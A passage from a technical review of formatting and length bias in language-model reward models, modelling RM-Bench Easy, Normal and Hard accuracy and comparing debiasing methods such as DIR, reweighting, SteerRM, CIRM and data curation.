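Two reference models are also necessary. One is trained on additional ordinary preference pairs, to measure the effect of more data alone. The other is trained on added pairs for all six styles, to measure how much direct training can achieve. Every model should receive the same total number of added pairs. The added pairs for each style should follow the earlier four-pair grid, because otherwise a model that had only learned to prefer plain text would appear to transfer to any style that adds polish.

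The experiment takes 45 training runs, with five random seeds for each of nine kinds of model. The standard deviation of accuracy on RM-Bench Hard between runs was 1.2 points in Wang and colleagues' Gemma 2 9B experiment. If the new models vary by the same amount, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so gains under 1.5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Testing on 1,000 prompts per style would keep the sampling error of a single accuracy near 50% to about three points either way, and less when both models answer the same prompts. By contrast, the intervals around Bharadwaj and colleagues' changes in skew extended 10 to 15 points on each side.

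Hard accuracy on the held-out style is not enough to identify transfer. Suppose that when styles match, the correct answer's lead in score varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve with average *a* and a standard deviation of 1, and that the style adds *b* to an answer's score. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, the accuracies are

$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(a+b), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(a), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(a-b)$$

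With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.7, the formulas give 88%, 69% and 42%, close to the RM-Bench averages that Wang and colleagues measured. The table shows what the accuracies on the held-out style would be if the added pairs changed *a* or *b* in different ways.

| Effect of the added pairs on the held-out style | *a* | *b* | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no transfer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 88% | 69% | 42% |
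| weaker preference for the style | 0.5 | 0.2 | 76% | 69% | 62% |
| better detection of errors | 1.0 | 0.7 | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| dislike of the style | 0.5 | −0.2 | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| stronger preference for the style | 0.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 69% | 31% |

Either a weaker preference for the style or better error detection can raise Hard accuracy from 42% to 62%. Easy and Normal accuracy distinguish the two causes, because Normal stays the same when only the preference weakens, while all three scores rise when the model gets better at finding errors. Both count as transfer, but better error detection should help with any style, while a weaker preference may extend only to styles that resemble those in the pairs.

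The model that has learned to penalize the style has the highest Hard score in the table, at 76%, but it loses accuracy when the correct answer has the style, which shows up as an Easy score below the Normal score. If people like the style for its own sake, overcorrection begins before Easy falls below Normal, so the developer also needs human comparisons for each held-out style. The last row shows the pattern to expect if correcting some styles pushes the reward model towards others.

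The same formulas turn the accuracies into a measure of how much transferred. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of Φ, then

$$b = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})}{2}$$

Suppose the model trained on additional ordinary pairs scores 88% and 42% on emoji items, which gives *b* = 0.69. The model trained on the five other styles scores 82% and 54%, giving 0.41, and the model trained on all six scores 76% and 62%, giving 0.20. Training on the five other styles then gives 0.28 of the 0.49 reduction in *b* that training on all six gives, or a little over half. A share near zero would mean that every style needs its own pairs.

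Results on different styles would show which ones share a feature in the network. Headings, bold type and lists are all Markdown, so success on headings after training on lists and bold type may mean only that the model has a general feature for Markdown symbols. Emojis and plain-prose padding don't use those symbols. If training on lists and bold type also reduced the model's bias toward emojis and padding, with Normal accuracy unchanged, that would be evidence of a broader feature for polished presentation. If the gain stopped at headings and tables, developers would know to make pairs for each family of styles.

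Languages and subjects can be held out in the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single-turn English questions, so their results don't show whether a model trained on English list pairs would still overrate lists in Japanese, or in the tenth reply of a long conversation. To test this, researchers would train on pairs in one language or subject and measure Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy in another, using the same styles. Normal accuracy matters even more here, because a reward model may already judge correctness less well in the second language, and pairs that only weaken a style preference cannot make up for that.

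## Debiasing the reward model without new pairs

If every family of styles needs its own counterfactual pairs, a developer has to keep writing and checking new ones. Several methods avoid this work by adding a penalty to the training loss, changing how much each existing pair counts, editing the trained network, or replacing the preference data with a larger and cleaner collection.

RM-Bench allows a rough comparison of most of these methods. As in the protocol for held-out styles, the Easy and Hard scores together estimate *b*, the model's preference for style, and the Normal score estimates *a*, its sensitivity to substance.

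### Penalties during training

A penalty method keeps the original pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, and adds a term that grows as the reward model's output depends more on a style. The developer has to name the style and label it in every answer, which is easy for length or bold type because a program can count both. A weight λ sets the penalty's strength.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Chaoqi Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims at counterfactual invariance by matching distributions. Its penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two groups P and Q through a similarity function *k*:

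$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(p,p')] + E[k(q,q')] - 2\,E[k(p,q)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is the average similarity between them. With a suitable *k*, the result is zero only when both groups have the same distribution.

Invariance does not require equal distributions, as explained earlier, and a penalty that forces them to be equal can do harm. Suppose 70% of formatted answers are correct and 40% of plain ones are. In the scoring formula *aC* + *bF*, formatted and plain answers have the same average score when 0.7*a* + *b* = 0.4*a*, which gives *b* = −0.3*a*. A correct answer then scores lower if it is formatted. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, similarly object that matching can pull together the scores of answers that really differ. They propose a rival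 method and did not test this one, whose code was not public, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The same arithmetic applies to a penalty on the correlation between score and style, since the correlation with a yes-or-no style is zero exactly when answers with and without the style have the same average score. Li and colleagues put format decoupling in this class. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, using a reward model with two output heads to separate format from content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also had to deal with formats that rarely appear. A batch of 128 pairs contains 256 answers, so if 1% of answers have emojis, only about two or three in the batch do, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

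Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create a format bias. They deleted every pair containing bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on pairs of answers identical except for format. The bold version won 57.5% of the time and the list version 51.0%. They then added pairs in which a bold answer is labeled better than the same answer without bold. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the bold version won 88.0% of the time. Because the answers in these pairs differ only in format, the model can lower its loss on them only by raising *b*. Pairs with the opposite label should have an equally large effect in the other direction, which fits the large changes that Bharadwaj and colleagues obtained from 1,000 pairs or fewer.

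### Removing information about the style

Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, penalises mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. For example, if a reward model favours answers of about 300 tokens over both shorter and longer ones, its scores may depend on length without being correlated with it.

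Training alternates between two steps.

1. For each pair, the method takes the difference between the network's last hidden vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. A small classifier learns to guess from this difference whether the chosen answer is, for example, the longer one.
2. The reward model updates its weights to rank the pairs correctly and to make the classifier's guess uninformative.

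If *H* is the difference vector, *s* the style label and *q* the classifier's probability, the penalty over a batch of *B* pairs is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\ln q(s_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\ln q(s_j \mid H_i)\right]$$

This is how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own label than a label drawn from another pair, and it is zero when *H* contains no information about the style. The published loss has a minus sign in front of this quantity, in both the equation and the algorithm, so minimising the loss would increase the information *H* contains about the style. A reimplementation should use a plus sign.

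Applying the penalty to pairs avoids part of the problem with matching distributions. Suppose the correct answer always wins and exactly one answer in each pair is formatted. The score gap is then *a* + *b* when the winner is formatted and *a* − *b* when it is plain, where *a* is the score for correctness and *b* is the score for formatting. These gaps are equal only when *b* = 0, so a model that scores only correctness incurs no penalty. This argument is weaker when some labels are wrong.

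For the format experiment, Li and colleagues added pairs that favored formatting to 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, an answer with bold text was preferred to the same answer without it, and in 1.4%, an answer with a list was preferred to the same answer without the list. The table shows how often each reward model then preferred the formatted version, and its accuracy on RewardBench.

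| Training method | Bold wins | List wins | RewardBench, mean of four categories | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 71.4% |
| Bradley-Terry loss, biased pairs removed | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| Format decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% | 72.8% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% | 80.1% |

All three remedies bring the win rates close to 50%. The experiment follows the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, who used 200 test pairs per format. This gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the remedies are indistinguishable on bias. They do differ on RewardBench, where filtering lowered the score by six points. That is a large drop if the filter deleted only the roughly 1,500 planted pairs. It probably removed every pair containing bold type or lists, as in the original study, including many useful comparisons. DIR lost 5.3 points in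 the category where the plain model was strongest and gained 6.5 to 8.7 in the other three.

The planted bias makes this an easy test because the researchers knew exactly which styles they had favoured, and the planted pairs did not differ in content. Length bias in ordinary preference data is harder to remove. DIR with λ = 1 lowered the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench only from 0.533 to 0.468. Setting λ to 10 gave 74.9% on Easy, 71.3% on Normal and 64.4% on Hard, a nearly flat profile with *b* at about 0.15, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly. The developer therefore has to tune λ, just as a developer who adds pairs has to tune how many to add. Training with DIR took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for the plain loss on the same eight GPUs.

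### Giving the existing pairs new weights

Wang and colleagues, whose Gemma 2 9B reward model provided the baseline scores in the first section, left the Skywork pairs unchanged and weighted each one. Their method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects each RM-Bench split.

They first sampled many networks whose weights lie close to those of the trained reward model and which still fit the training data well. For each network they recorded the loss on every training pair and on every split. If the networks that fit a pair badly tend to do well on Hard, then giving that pair less weight should improve Hard accuracy. The covariance between the two losses measures this. For a pair *z* with loss $\ell_z$, a split with loss φ, and an average training loss *L*, the susceptibility is

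$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_z - L)$$

A positive value means that giving the pair more weight raises the loss on the split. The researchers wanted to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses, so they solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should do this. The calculation gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight, and for those they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained the reward model again on the weighted pairs.

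Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal fell by 1.5, so the overall score stayed level. In the formulas from the previous section, *b* fell from 0.67 to 0.23 and *a* fell from 0.54 to 0.50. The reweighting removed about two thirds of the style preference but did not make the model better at finding errors.

Chat and code show this most clearly. On chat prompts, accuracy on the Hard split rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, making up 36 of the 43 points by which it had trailed the Normal split. On code, where the model could hardly tell working programs from broken ones, accuracy on all three splits changed by less than a point.

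On Chat, Easy and Hard accuracy both ended at about 66%, so the model no longer favoured either style on average. But Normal accuracy was 74.3%, so this average may hide a preference for formatting on some prompts and against it on others. The rewritten versions also differ in content, which would contribute to the gap between Normal and the other two.

The worst side effect was a 44.1-point drop in Easy accuracy on prompts where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred answer was at least twice as long as the rejected refusal, which was short. These pairs received an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop to 13.3 points and kept the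 gain on Hard. Added pairs that penalise length could do the same harm, so a developer should check how they affect prompts like these.

A second target set separate goals for each of the five kinds of prompt. On RM-Bench, the Hard score rose by 10.2 points, the Easy score fell by 5.6 and the overall score rose by 1.7. The refusal problem almost disappeared. But the score on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the result, so a gain there and a loss on RewardBench 2 suggest that the finer target was partly fitted to RM-Bench. They had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so there was no fully independent test.

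The weights mostly adjusted for length. They correlated with the difference in word count (−0.23), and their correlations with bullets, headings and numbering nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. However, reweighting by length alone did much worse. It pushed Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, which would cost $6,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 for 50,000 rewrites. When reused on other models without recalculation, the weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

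### Editing the trained reward model

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders and changes no weights. These auxiliary networks break a language model's internal activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for common base models.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain version of the same words. Sun and colleagues ran both versions through the reward model, ranked the features by how strongly and consistently Markdown raised their activity, and selected the top ten. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method sets those ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

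On average across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard rose from 46.2% to 53.5%, Easy fell from 88.1% to 83.0%, and Normal fell from 74.2% to 73.1%. The small loss on Normal may come from the autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations imperfectly and so shifts scores slightly.

The choice of features matters. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between the Markdown and plain activations. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models, this raised the score on Hard from 47.3% to 81.5%, but lowered it on Normal from 74.9% to 54.0% and on Easy from 88.9% to 20.8%. The edited model preferred plain text and could barely judge substance.

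Features found on one model also work less well on another. Applied to a reward model from the Tulu 3 project, the Skywork features raised Hard from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. That model's own features had raised Hard by ten points and left Normal unchanged. Sun and colleagues present the Skywork result as successful transfer, but the transfer succeeded only on the Hard split.

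The model at first detects different formatting styles separately. Most of the format features lie in the first few layers, and the ones the researchers examined respond to particular symbols. One responds to the asterisks that mark bold type, and others to list markers, heading signs and code delimiters. Later layers may still combine these styles into one signal that raises the score.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons. Their method, CIRM, targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. It finds the neurons whose activity at the end of the answer rises or falls most closely with each feature, then fixes them at their median value. These neurons then have the same activity for two answers of different lengths, so they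 can no longer contribute to the score gap. The intervention is meant to make the score reflect only the causal paths from answer to reward that bypass the fixed neurons.

CIRM was compared with two corrections that adjust only the final score. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the regression method estimates how length affects the score and subtracts the estimated effect.

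| Correction | GRM (2B): Easy | Normal | Hard | FsfairX (8B): Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

CIRM hardly changed the bias, and for FsfairX it fixed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. Shinoda and colleagues stress that it avoids a trade-off between Easy and Hard, but any edit with almost no effect would also avoid one. The plain length penalty did better on Normal and Hard combined and had the highest overall score for both models. The regression overcorrected badly on FsfairX, which then preferred the shorter style.

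The results change when language models train on the rewards. Llama 3 8B, trained on preferences labelled by FsfairX, won 49.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2, or 37.8% after adjustment for length. With the length penalty the figures were 46.9% and 44.0%, and with CIRM they were 51.2% and 39.5%. The adjusted figures are more reliable because the judge was a language model, and such judges may favour longer answers. By that measure, the length penalty again did better than CIRM.

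Gemma 2 used more exclamation marks when trained on preferences from the length-penalised GRM model, averaging 0.66 per answer compared with 0.50 without the penalty. This is a small instance of the shift between styles that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes, although bold type became less common.

### Curating preference data

The later Skywork reward models rely on much more data rather than fine adjustment. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, about 340 times as many as in the older Skywork data, and did not target a particular style.

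On RM-Bench, the two versions described in the first section have a *b* of about 0.4, similar to the average model after SteerRM. Their *a* is much higher, about 1.6 for the Llama version and 1.1 for the Qwen version, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for the other models in this section. They do well on Hard mainly because they detect errors better, and only partly because style affects their scores less. The comparison is loose because the models differ in more than their training data.

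He and colleagues got a small gain on the smallest of these models, which suggests that custom-made pairs may add little for a developer who already has such a model.

### Comparing the methods with added pairs

The table gives *a* and *b*, calculated from each study's RM-Bench accuracies. The starting models differ, so only changes within a row are meaningful. The DIR figures come from an experiment whose training data also contained planted flattery, and the DIR model had penalties for both length and flattery.

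| Method | *b* before | *b* after | *a* before | *a* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Reweighting, simple target | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reweighting, separate targets | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| SteerRM, mean of six models | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| CIRM on FsfairX | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Length penalty on FsfairX | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

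Apart from curation, these methods mostly lower *b* and leave *a* unchanged, as the algebra predicts for methods that supply no new examples of errors. DIR may be an exception, but its row has no error estimates. Besides curation, the main way to raise *a* is to use pairs in which only the substance changes.

A developer also has to know what each method requires.

| Method | Must the developer name the style? | Main cost | Normal accuracy |
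|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | yes, and label it in every pair | a third more training time | 72.8% to 75.1% |
| Reweighting | no, but a benchmark must vary it | about 2,000 GPU-hours, then retraining | down 1.5 or up 0.6 points |
| SteerRM | yes, through 500 rewritten answers | no training, but needs a published autoencoder | down 1.0 point |
| CIRM | yes, with a formula for each style | no training, a search over settings | up 0.4 or unchanged |
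| Curation | no | 26 million pairs | 85.7% and 95.0% |

None of these studies trained the same reward model on counterfactual pairs, so none shows whether its method works better or worse than writing such pairs. Crome does not provide this comparison either, because its developers did not test it on RM-Bench, as Wang and colleagues point out. DynaCF comes closest, but its developers tested stripped pairs only in combination with reweighting.

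Debiasing without new pairs can still rely on existing pairs written to reduce bias. The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias, a set of pairs that other researchers wrote to counter style bias in reward models. Wang and colleagues found that their method gave these pairs more weight than average, so part of its effect came from them. OffsetBias does not target formatting, however. When Zhang and colleagues tested FsfairX before and after training on OffsetBias data, its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

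SteerRM offers the easiest way to run the missing comparison, because its 500 answers in two versions are the style ties a developer would otherwise have to write. The developer could zero the ten features in one copy of a reward model, fine-tune a second copy on the 500 pairs labelled as ties and mixed with ordinary preference data, and compare the two copies on all three splits.
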